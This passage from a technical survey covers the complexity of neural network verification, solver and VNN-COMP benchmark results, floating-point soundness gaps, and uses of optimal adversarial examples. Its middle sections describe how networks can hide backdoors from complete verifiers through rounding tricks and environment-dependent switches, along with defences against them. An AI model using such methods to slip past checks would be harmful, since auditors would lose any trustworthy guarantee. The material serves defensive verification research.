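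Verifying narrow networks can also be hard. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, study networks with one input between 0 and 1, a few neurons per layer and any number of layers. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer and is NP-complete with four. Its complexity with two or three is unknown when the input can be any number in the range.

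Their construction encodes the truth values of a formula's variables as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Successive layers extract the digits and evaluate the clauses. Because a ReLU network's output is continuous in its input, numbers with different leading digits must be some distance apart. Using only the digits 1 and 3 guarantees this.

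Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain digits that no valid encoding uses, and an attacker may choose any of these numbers. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a subnetwork, two neurons wide, whose output is zero only close to the 2ⁿ valid encodings of n variables. A fourth neuron in the later layers carries this output to the end of the network, so that an invalid input can't pass as a solution.

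The result depends on precise arithmetic, because the hard cases need an input whose precision grows with the formula. Ordinary networks don't have such inputs. A single-precision number has room for only about 12 digits in base 4, enough to encode 12 variables, and a program could try all 4,096 combinations of their values.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, reach the same width-4 result by simulating a general-purpose computer, and extend it to a network that repeatedly takes its own output as input. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether the output ever enters a given region. They also show that six neurons per layer are enough for NP-completeness with smooth activations such as tanh, if the question allows a small tolerance. They interpret these results to mean that the computation needed for certification grows with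 depth or the number of repetitions, and that limiting the width can't prevent this. This matters most for a network that controls a machine over many time steps.

None of these theorems shows that the problem is hard for a typical trained network. Soltanalian states this explicitly, and Marro and Lombardi point out that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely training is to produce them. A theorem about average networks would need assumptions about the training data, and such proofs exist only for special cases. The theorems also describe how solving time grows as networks get arbitrarily large, so only experiments can show whether a particular network with 200 neurons will take a second or a year.

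### How often solvers have found the optimum

Tsay and colleagues (2021) made the most direct measurements for the optimal adversary problem. They took the first 100 test images of each dataset, picked a random wrong class for each image, and gave the solver Gurobi 9.1 one hour per problem on a desktop computer. The table compares the big-M formulation with their partition formulation, which splits each neuron's inputs into groups.

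| Network | l1 radius | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 10 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 2.5 | 92 | 100 | 94 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 5 | 38 | 59 | 48 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.25 | 68 | 86 | 87 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 100 | 5 | 62 | 69 | 85 |
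| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 100 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 34 |

At radius 5 on MNIST, doubling the width of both layers cut the number of problems that big-M solved from 100 to 38. With two groups, the new formulation solved 59 and reduced the average time on the problems that all the formulations solved from 1,587 seconds to 588. With more groups, it eventually solved fewer problems than big-M, 31 with ten groups and 22 with twenty. Adding the most violated convex-hull inequality for each neuron to big-M at the start raised its count to 51, so part of the gain was available without the new formulation.

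Tsay and colleagues chose these radii so that big-M could solve at least some problems within the hour. The table therefore shows where the method begins to fail, not how it performs on typical problems. Solvers and computers have improved since 2021, so the same tests would probably go better today. But exact runs still timed out in the 2025 GAMS test, on networks with only 160 to 300 hidden neurons.

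The verification runs of Tsay and colleagues stopped as soon as the solver found the sign of the largest margin, which let them use larger networks. The biggest was a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 4,852 nodes. At an l∞ radius of 0.007, the solver decided 80 problems with big-M and 95 with two groups. At 0.010, it decided 40 and 72. Four groups did worse than big-M at both radii. On a similar MNIST network with 3,604 nodes, nearly every run failed at a radius of 0.1, with one problem solved using big-M and five using two groups. The optimal adversary tests used the l1 norm, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but only the verification runs reached networks of this size.

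Minimum distortion was the hardest of the three problems. On the network with two layers of 100 neurons each, the big-M formulation solved 7 instances and the two-group formulation solved 13. On the smaller network, with two layers of 50, big-M solved 52 and the two-group formulation solved 93.

### What verifiers can decide today

Specialised verifiers now attempt much larger networks than these, but almost always to answer a yes/no question. The best public comparison is the annual VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Kaulen and colleagues report on the 2025 competition, which ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and had nine more benchmarks in an extended track. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

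α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4 and CORA with 987.2. The winner decided 2,575 problems in the regular track, 1,493 by proving the property and 1,082 by finding a counterexample. NeuralSAT decided 2,437. Under a second scoring rule, which tolerated tiny rounding differences in counterexamples, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 points, so no other tool beat it on any regular benchmark. A full score doesn't mean that it solved every problem, since the scale depends on the best tool and not on the number of problems.

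| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | regular |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | regular |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | regular |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | regular |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | regular |
| Image generation | up to 68 million | 5 | regular |
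| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,000 | extended |

These are the sizes people submitted, not sizes at which verification reliably succeeds. The VGG-16 benchmark includes problems where only one pixel can change and problems where all 150,528 input values can. Only four of the seven tools attempted it. The lattice and image-generation networks have tens of millions of parameters but at most five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region directly. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are a better test of verification on image classifiers when many pixels can change. They allow 100 seconds per problem and leave out images that simple bound propagation can prove safe.

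The seventh competition, held in Lisbon in 2026, again compared scalability and speed on standard hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The competition poses only yes/no questions, which are easier than finding the optimum, so its results don't show how large a network a verifier could handle when searching for the optimum. The largest network for which Tsay and colleagues proved optima was their CIFAR-10 network with two layers of 100 neurons, which has about 320,000 parameters. Marro and Lombardi computed exact minimum distortions for networks with at most about 80,000 parameters. The networks in the competition's regular image benchmarks are roughly ten times as large as the CIFAR-10 network.

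### What sets the cost besides size

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Tsay and colleagues tested an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network with the same hidden layers. Both have 200 hidden neurons, and so at most 200 on/off variables, but the CIFAR-10 network has more than three times as many parameters because it has more inputs. At an l1 radius of 5, big-M still solved more problems on the CIFAR-10 network (62) than on the MNIST network (38).

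A larger radius requires more of those variables, because it widens the range of every pre-activation and more ranges then include zero. On the MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons, increasing the radius from 2.5 to 5 reduced the number of problems big-M solved from 92 to 38. Conversely, Tjeng and colleagues could handle much larger networks because most neurons in them were stable.

A 2025 competition benchmark called Relusplitter isolates this effect by rewriting the network in an existing problem so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function it computes. This is always possible. For example, if a stable neuron's output z lies between 0 and 2, it can be rewritten as 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), which has the same value but needs two unstable neurons. Two networks with identical outputs have identical optimal adversarial examples, but finding them can therefore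 take very different amounts of time.

Plate and colleagues also used their 1,080 small networks, which approximate three bumpy test functions, to measure how depth, training and preparation affect solving time. The networks have one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and they gave Gurobi five minutes to find the smallest output of each.

Depth determined whether Gurobi could solve networks with ordinary training. With 50 neurons per layer, it solved none with more than four hidden layers, and for the bumpiest of the three functions it already failed at three layers.

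The next table shows the effects of changes that Plate and colleagues made one at a time. The weight penalty (l1 regularisation) adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by the given factor, to the training loss. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. The last two columns give the change in the share of stable neurons, in percentage points, and the solving time relative to the unchanged network.

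| Change | Solved with it | Solved without it | Stable neurons | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty, 10⁻⁷ | 287 of 360 | 151 | +21 | 0.28 |
| Weight penalty, 10⁻⁵ | 352 of 360 | 151 | +12 | 0.11 |
| Weight penalty, 10⁻³ | 349 of 360 | 151 | +38 | 0.03 |
| Bound tightening | 912 of 1,080 | 911 | +5.5 | 0.57 |
| Rescaled weights | 307 of 360 | 303 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Rescaling and tightening | 299 of 360 | 303 | +7.2 | 0.47 |
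| ReLU clipped at 2 | 609 of 720 | 608 | +2.9 | 0.93 |
| Dropout, 10% | 146 of 240 | 217 | −20 | 5.8 |

The weight penalty had by far the largest effect. Even the smallest factor nearly doubled the number of networks solved, and a factor of 10⁻⁵ made almost all of them solvable. The penalty shrinks the limits in the big-M constraints and makes more neurons stable, and at higher factors it also reduces the number of linear regions. Strong penalties made the networks less accurate, especially on the bumpiest function, but moderate ones sometimes improved accuracy on new data.

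Bound tightening almost halved the solving time but did not make more networks solvable. Rescaling the weights shrank the limits more than tightening did but saved only 6% of the time, which is unsurprising because rescaling only changes the units. Combining the two saved more than half the time on average, although Plate and colleagues suspect that a few extreme cases account for much of that. With clipped ReLUs, the extra on/off variables nearly cancelled out the benefit of smaller limits.

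Dropout had the opposite effect because it forces a network to store information redundantly. This produced about four times as many linear regions and made the optimisation nearly six times slower.

The time ratios cover only problems that Gurobi solved both with and without the change. They leave out problems it could solve only with the weight penalty, so they probably understate the penalty's benefit. The tests also used networks with two inputs and sought the smallest output over a fixed region, so the exact ratios may not carry over to image classifiers. A weight penalty probably still shortens solving times for those classifiers, since it also made many more neurons stable in Anderson and colleagues' MNIST network.

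Training can also target stability directly. Plate and colleagues describe a penalty that is low when a neuron's lower and upper limits have the same sign, meaning the neuron is stable, and high when the signs differ. In earlier work, networks trained with a smooth version of this penalty were faster to verify than networks trained with l1 regularisation, because more of their neurons were stable. Training that keeps a proved bound low has a similar effect. One of the 2025 competition's benchmarks compares such methods with ordinary training on networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, using a short time limit to reward quick proofs.

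All these methods produce a different network, and a proof about the new network doesn't apply to the original. They suit a developer who can still choose how to train a model, but an auditor who has to examine a model already in use can rely only on bound tightening, rescaling and better solvers.

### Transformers

The problem is much harder to solve exactly for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and apply softmax to some of them. A MILP can't represent either step exactly, so a solver can't find a transformer's optimal adversarial example the way it can for a ReLU network. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT instead compute upper bounds that account for both operations.

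The vision-transformer benchmark in the 2025 competition shows how small these models must be for verification. Its two networks have two and three layers, three attention heads and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their developers, the α,β-CROWN team, also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that becomes linear after training. Verifiers have 100 seconds to prove a network safe at an l∞ radius of 1/255, which is a single grey level. The benchmark leaves out images that a thorough PGD attack could break and those that simple bounds could prove safe, leaving 200 problems that neither method settles. It went into the extended track because fewer than half of the teams voted to put it in the regular one.

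Larger transformers appear in the competition's image-generation benchmark, but the generator has only five inputs, each restricted to a small range. In the sentence-classification benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines a separate classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. A proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, but it does not cover the language model that produced those numbers.

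## When can a proved optimum be wrong about the network in use?

The earlier guarantees assume that the network in exact arithmetic, the solver's model of it, and the program that runs all agree. They never agree completely, because the solver works with limited precision and accepts small violations of its constraints, and the running program rounds the result of nearly every operation. The differences are usually harmless, but they can matter if the largest margin is close to zero or if someone has designed the network to exploit them. The verifier can also contain a programming error.

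### Solver tolerances

A MILP solver treats an on/off variable as 0 or 1 if it is within a small tolerance of that value, commonly 0.00001. In the big-M formulation, the constraint h ≤ U·a then lets a neuron that the solver counts as off have an output of up to 0.00001 × U. This error is negligible with the tight limit U = 1 for h₁ in the example network. With loose limits of −100,000 and 100,000, h₁ can be as large as 1 while the solver counts the neuron as off. The solver could then accept the original input (0, 0) as an adversarial example with a margin of 1.5, although its real margin is −1.5.

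This error overstates the margin, so it produces false attacks. Rounding can also hide real attacks. Suppose the true upper limit of a pre-activation is 0.000000001, but rounding makes it slightly negative. The solver then treats the neuron as always off and removes it. This is harmless unless a later layer multiplies the neuron's output by a very large weight.

The gap allowed between the solver's two bounds adds a further error. With a relative gap of 0.01%, a reported optimum of 9.40 could be about 0.001 below the true one.

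### How rounding can change the sign of a margin

Floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in single precision and about 16 in double precision. The effect of this limit is easier to see with three digits. Suppose the correct logit is 101 and the wrong logit is the sum 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4.

| Calculation | Wrong logit | Margin |
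|---|---|---|
| Exact | 101.6 | 0.6 |
| Three digits, largest number first | 100 | −1 |
| Three digits, smallest numbers first | 102 | 1 |

If the computer starts with 100, adding each 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. If it adds the 0.4s first, they total 1.6, and adding 100 gives 101.6, which rounds to 102. The predicted class therefore depends on the order of addition, which can differ between processors and software libraries.

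In single precision, numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, so rounding in a short sum can change the predicted class only when the margin is roughly that small. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) deliberately searched for margins this small and found inputs that refuted the robustness claims of two verifiers.

### A network built to fool a complete verifier

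Rounding errors can be large. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network that misled MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP-based verifier. The network has one input between 0 and 1. For inputs up to 0.5, one neuron receives the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight. The correct result is 1, which selects one class. Above 0.5, the neuron switches off and the network selects the other class.

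In double precision, adding 1 to a large enough ω has no effect, so ω + 1 − ω evaluates to 0. The running program adds the 1 last and gets the right answer, but three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK) lost the 1 to rounding and treated the neuron as always off. Zombori and colleagues asked whether the input 0.75 had an adversarial example anywhere in the valid range. Every input up to 0.5 is one, yet the solvers found none in any of 8,500 versions of the network.

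A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, weights averaging about 2 are enough. At this value of ω, 92% to 99% of the disguised networks fooled all three solvers, depending on the settings. At larger values, all of them did.

They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the backdoor shifts the predicted digit by one. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the test accuracy stays at 98.11%. An attacker with an l∞ radius of 0.1 can always brighten it enough to trigger the backdoor. The worst-case error rate is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

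Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, leaving a value far larger than 1 in magnitude. About half the time this value is negative and the backdoor stays off permanently. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the solver can detect it. In one such test, MIPVerify detected the backdoor for 98.3% of the images. The defence didn't change the classifier's accuracy, but it is specific to this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

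### Bounds that are correct for the wrong network

A verifier can miss a backdoor even if it makes no rounding errors itself. Suppose a neuron computes 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 in single precision, where numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. The result is 1 if the large numbers are cancelled first, but 0 if the 1 is first added to −10⁸, because that sum rounds back to −10⁸.

A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. If it cancels the large numbers first, its lower and upper bounds on the neuron's output are both 1. That is correct for the exact network, but a program that uses the other order outputs 0. The verifier is sound in theory because its bounds contain every exact value, but it is unsound in practice because they can miss the value the program computes. With the program's order, outward rounding would have given a range from 0 to 8,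 which contains both results.

An attacker can use this neuron as a switch that turns on in one computing environment and off in another. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that Szász and colleagues planted such backdoors, triggered by the order of addition or the numerical precision. These backdoors need no change to the input, whereas Zombori and colleagues' backdoor needed a particular pixel value. A proof about the exact network cannot rule them out, however carefully the verifier calculates.

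A proof covers the running program only if the verifier accounts for the program's number format and the order of its operations. That order may vary when a processor adds numbers in parallel. Zombori and colleagues note that the number of possible orders can grow exponentially with the length of the sum. The proof has to hold for all of them.

### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Murray tested whether rounding causes false proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. He used a certifier based on a Lipschitz constant, which is the most the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin is −2 at the original image and the constant is 5, the network is safe up to an l2 radius of 0.4. The certifier calculates in exact fractions and has a formally verified implementation, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network itself.

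False certificates existed for ordinary single-precision networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At standard radii, a PGD attack found no real 8-bit images that refuted a certificate for the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 network, though it could have missed some.

The result changed when Murray added a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the large numbers cause rounding errors. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the MNIST certificates were now demonstrably false, as were 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The certifier could not detect the change because its calculation ignores rounding.

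So rounding is a minor problem for a developer who verifies an honestly trained network with a comfortable margin, but a more serious one for an auditor who receives a network from someone with a reason to cheat.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Programming errors are harder to notice, because on difficult problems nobody knows the right answer. If one verifier reports that a network is safe and no attack succeeds, the report could be correct or the result of a bug. At the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark as safe, and the organisers later found this result unsound.

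Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solve this problem by training networks to have adversarial examples at known positions. For each chosen input, they pick a random point near the edge of the allowed region and train the network both to misclassify that point and to resist PGD everywhere else.

These two goals conflict, so the training needs two adjustments. The wrong class should lead by only a small amount at the planted point, because a large lead makes the point easier for attacks to find. The training also reuses the last 300 attacks on each input, so that fixing one weakness doesn't reopen an earlier one. When it used only the latest attack, no planted example stayed hidden.

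Zhou and colleagues planted 260 examples in 26 small networks and kept the 206 that survived both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In the two networks they measured, moving a planted example by an average of 0.0003 in one and 0.0007 in the other was enough to restore the correct class.

A verifier that reports any of the 206 problems as safe must be wrong. Three did:

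- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made false claims about networks with average pooling. Both use a software library that assumed each pooling window starts where the last one ends, which wasn't true of these networks. The developers have since fixed it.
- The 2023 version of Marabou made false claims about 29 of the 30 hidden examples in one tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

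PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, although neither could run on the transformers.

Passing this test doesn't rule out small errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke two verifiers by shrinking the radius and the neurons' ranges, and the benchmark exposed the fault only after they had shrunk these by at least 26%. Rounding errors are many orders of magnitude smaller.

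### When a counterexample depends on the hardware

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools under two rules. The strict rule counted a counterexample only if it violated the property, with no error allowed, when the organisers ran it on their own system. The second rule allowed an error of 0.000001.

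| Tool | Counterexamples found | False claims of safety | Points, strict rule | Points, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

Under the strict rule, the 30 false claims earned points as if they were correct. The organisers added the tolerance because some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another, where rounding gave slightly different outputs. They had not seen this in earlier competitions. They are considering using the known answers, where these exist, in future competitions.

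The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so α,β-CROWN's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. NeuralSAT and CORA also answered all 100 problems correctly on another benchmark with known answers, built from 3-SAT formulas. Their failures may therefore be specific to near-ties or to the kinds of network in SoundnessBench.

### Checking a reported attack

The simplest safeguard is to run the input the solver returns through the program in use. This would show that the attack at (0, 0) is false.

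The input should be saved in its final format before the check. A solver may return a grey level of 0.4137, but an 8-bit image stores only multiples of 1/255, so saving it can change each pixel by up to 0.002. This change is far larger than ordinary rounding error in the network, and it can lower the margin or move the image slightly outside the radius. If the network runs on several kinds of hardware, the check has to be repeated on each.

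This safeguard works only for attacks the solver finds. A claim that no adversarial example exists, or that no input has a higher margin, can't be checked this way because there is no input to run.

### Leaving room for rounding

A proof of safety still holds after rounding if its upper bound is below −2δ, where δ is the most that rounding can change any logit. It is hard to find a δ that holds for every input within the radius, not just the original.

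Murray derives such a limit for the Lipschitz certifier and proves the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The new certifier rejected every certificate known to be false. The table shows the share of test images that are both correctly classified and proved safe.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
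| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The last column uses a double-precision run of the network to estimate the rounding more tightly. The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its images have large total magnitudes compared with the radius. A network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point on handwritten characters. In double precision, the allowance caused no loss on any network. In half precision, which keeps about three digits, the certifier could not prove any image safe.

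Allowing for rounding can reduce what other verifiers are able to prove by much more. ERAN's GPUPoly, which uses bound propagation, allows for rounding at every step, and the allowances compound from layer to layer. In single precision, it proved almost nothing on four of five image networks.

Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume exact arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes a significant gap between soundness in theory and in implementation. For MILP solvers, *FMIPVerify* accounts for floating-point execution, but Murray notes that its tests used images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

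### Proofs that another program can check

A solver's upper bound doesn't have to be trusted if another program can recompute it. The β multipliers from branch and bound make this possible, because any non-negative value gives a valid bound. When h₁ is on in the example network, β = 1 gives z₂ ≤ 0. If the solver returns 0.999 because of rounding, then

z₂ + 0.999·z₁ = 1.999x₁ − 0.001x₂ − 1.999,

which is never more than 0.001 on the square. The bound is slightly looser but still valid. A checker can therefore take the solver's approximate multipliers and recalculate the bound with exact fractions or outward rounding. Jia and Rinard cite a 2004 paper by Neumaier and Shcherbina on safe bounds of this kind for mixed-integer programs.

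A complete proof also has to list the cases and show that they cover every input. The checker is much simpler than the solver, so it is easier to get right. But a hard problem can have millions of cases, which all have to be stored and checked.

Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method is tied to a particular verifier. The competition's organisers want to require proofs of safety eventually. Checking these proofs would expose bugs like the pooling error if the checker interprets the network correctly. It wouldn't expose the environment-dependent backdoors, because the proofs would still be about the exact network.

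### Verifying the program itself

The most direct approach is to verify the code that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write each network as a self-contained C program, because exchange formats such as ONNX, which the competition uses, omit details needed to verify the code.

One of their examples is SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. A proof that assumes the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

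Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%, and didn't settle the rest. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference. They conclude that the tools can't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

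The method that models the running program most closely currently handles only the smallest networks. A practical compromise is to verify the exact network, require a margin well below zero, and deploy it with a fixed number format and order of operations.

### What a correct optimum leaves out

Even if the proof is correct for the running program, it covers only one original image. Proofs for 10,000 test images can be used to estimate how many similar images are safe, but each new image must be checked separately. A proof of safety at one radius covers all smaller radii but no larger ones.

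A proof for l∞ changes also covers l2 and l1 changes of the same radius, but a proof for l2 changes covers l∞ changes only within a much smaller radius. On MNIST, an l2 proof at a radius of 0.3 covers l∞ changes only up to 0.3/28, or about 0.011.

Physical changes, such as moving the camera, rarely fit any of these regions. Kaulen and colleagues report that one competition benchmark uses a detailed 3D model of a room to bound how each pixel can change as the camera moves by tiny distances, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate slanted digits. A proof on that benchmark covers only the slants that the second network can produce.

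Preprocessing can also change the problem. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25 before passing them to the network, a change of 0.1 in the image becomes a change of 0.4 in the network's input. A radius of 0.1 at the network's input would then allow changes of only 0.025 in the image. Cropping, resizing and compression can also alter or remove an adversarial change, so the model needs to include them if the guarantee is to cover images as they come from the camera.

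Finally, the formulation assumes that every allowed input still belongs to the original class. At an l∞ radius of 0.5, this is false for MNIST, because a uniformly grey image is within the radius of every digit. Whatever digit the network predicts, the image counts as an adversarial example for the other nine. At smaller radii, someone has to judge whether the altered image still shows the original digit.

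## What are optimal adversarial examples used for?

In most work on optimal adversarial examples, researchers search for them to test a finished network. The same kind of search can also help repair a network, screen its inputs, attack a network whose weights are secret, or find the worst case for a planning decision. For three of these four uses, researchers have tried a heuristic instead of the exact search.

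### Repairing a network with a few examples

The usual way to make a network robust is to repeatedly generate adversarial versions of the training images and train on them. An exact solver would be far too slow for this because each adversarial example requires solving a separate mixed-integer problem, as Kronqvist (2024) points out in *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques*. Tsay and colleagues' two-group formulation averaged 588 seconds on the easier problems for an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons. One pass through the 60,000 training images would therefore take more than a year on one computer, and training takes many passes. Each weight update also changes which inputs are optimal, so old solutions soon go out of date.

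Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, fine-tune a trained network on only 10 to 50 adversarial examples. The examples stay fixed, and the weights and biases w become the unknowns. If ŵ stands for their original values, the problem is

minimise ‖w − ŵ‖₂²

subject to

- f_j(x) ≥ f_k(x) + δ for every adversarial example x and every wrong class k, where δ is a small lead such as 0.00001
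- a training loss no higher than before

These constraints are not linear in the weights, so the algorithm replaces each one with a linear approximation around the current weights. A solver can handle the resulting convex problem, but the solution usually violates some of the real constraints because the approximations are accurate only near those weights. The algorithm therefore adds new approximations at that solution and solves again, for 20 rounds. It also tries weights partway between the original ones and each solution. It
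picks the final network by balancing the training loss against the remaining errors on the adversarial examples.

| Network | Examples used | Accuracy without attack | Under one-step attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 98.55% | 15.67% | 4.02% |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.46% | 61.54% | 45.87% |
| MNIST | 50 | 98.46% | 74.77% | 65.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 82.79% | 33.39% | 30.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82.20% | 36.71% | 36.36% |
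| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.18% | 42.35% | 43.86% |

The table shows the weighting that did best against PGD in each case. Adding 50 adversarial examples to the MNIST training set and training as usual left the accuracy under PGD at 5.53%. Fine-tuning took two to nine hours on a laptop for the MNIST network and 19 to 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 network.

Zhao and Kronqvist found these examples with PGD, not an exact solver. They ran PGD on the training set, ranked the results by how far the leading wrong class was ahead of the correct one, and took the worst few from each class. The experiment therefore supports fine-tuning on a few examples with large margins, but it doesn't test whether proved optima would work better than PGD's results.

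The attacks used for testing were also weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took only three steps, and in the last row of the table it lowered accuracy less than the one-step attack did, a warning sign of a poor attack or masked gradients. Robust accuracy might be much lower under AutoAttack or an exact method.

In theory, fine-tuning on a finite number of examples can make a network robust around every training image it already classifies correctly, provided the problem has a solution. Correcting one example with a lead of δ also corrects the inputs very close to it, because the logits change at a bounded rate, and a finite number of these small neighbourhoods covers the whole region. But even if each corrected example protected an l∞ neighbourhood half as wide as the allowed region, a single image of 784 grey pixels would need at least 2⁷⁸⁴ examples.

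### Why robust weights are harder to find than attacks

An attacker looks for an input that the network misclassifies, while someone training a robust network looks for weights with which the network correctly classifies every input within the radius.

To prove that finding such weights is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, Marro and Lombardi take a logic formula with two groups of variables and build a network whose weights represent one group and whose inputs represent the other. Finding robust weights then amounts to choosing values for the first group that work whatever values the second group takes, which is a standard problem of the same class. In practice, such formulas are much harder to solve than ordinary satisfiability problems.

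The training problem restricts which weights are allowed. Without this restriction, a network that ignored its input and always predicted the same class would count as perfectly robust.

### Checking inputs at run time

Marro and Lombardi's proof of concept, Counter-Attack, checks each input as it arrives, without modifying the network. It runs an untargeted attack on the input. If the attack finds another input within the radius that the network classifies differently, Counter-Attack flags the original and either rejects it or passes it to a person or a slower, more robust model.

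The check works because distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker changes a correctly classified image x into a misclassified image x′ within the radius, then x is also within the radius of x′, and the model assigns it a different class. An exact attack on x′ is therefore certain to succeed, and Counter-Attack flags the image. This doesn't require knowing the correct class, or even whether anyone has altered the image.

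An attacker who goes beyond the radius can escape only by reaching an input whose whole neighbourhood has the same wrong class. The change must be at least the minimum distortion plus the radius of the check, because stepping back towards the original by that radius must still give a misclassified input. In the example network, the minimum distortion is 9/11, or about 0.82. With a check at radius 0.5, an attacker would have to move at least 1.32 or so, outside the square of inputs allowed earlier.

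Finding such an input again has the form "there is an x such that for every y", and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Running the check is only NP-hard, so the defender now has the easier problem in the worst case. But Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy in practice when the attacker's radius is much larger than the check's.

Counter-Attack also inconveniences honest users, because it flags every input near a boundary between classes, even if nobody has altered it. The exact error rates that Tjeng and colleagues computed give a rough idea of how often this would happen. In their MNIST network trained for an l∞ radius of 0.1, about 2.5% of test images were correctly classified but vulnerable, and an exact check at that radius would flag all of them. In the network trained for a radius of 0.4, about 23% were correctly classified but vulnerable at that radius. An unflagged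 prediction can still be wrong, because a network may misclassify an unaltered image that is far from any boundary.

An exact check can take minutes or hours per input, which is too slow for most systems. Replacing it changes what a result proves:

| Method used for the check | If it flags the input | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | Another class exists within the radius | No other class exists within the radius |
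| Heuristic attack | Another class exists within the radius | Unknown |
| Proved lower bound on the distance to another class | Unknown | No other class exists within the radius |

A heuristic check can therefore let an attack through. Marro and Lombardi's attack pools have small average errors, but the errors may be larger against an attacker who knows which heuristic is running and looks for inputs on which it fails. Marro and Lombardi suggest combining heuristic attacks with lower bounds, which would leave only the inputs that neither method can settle.

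### Attacks that survive retraining

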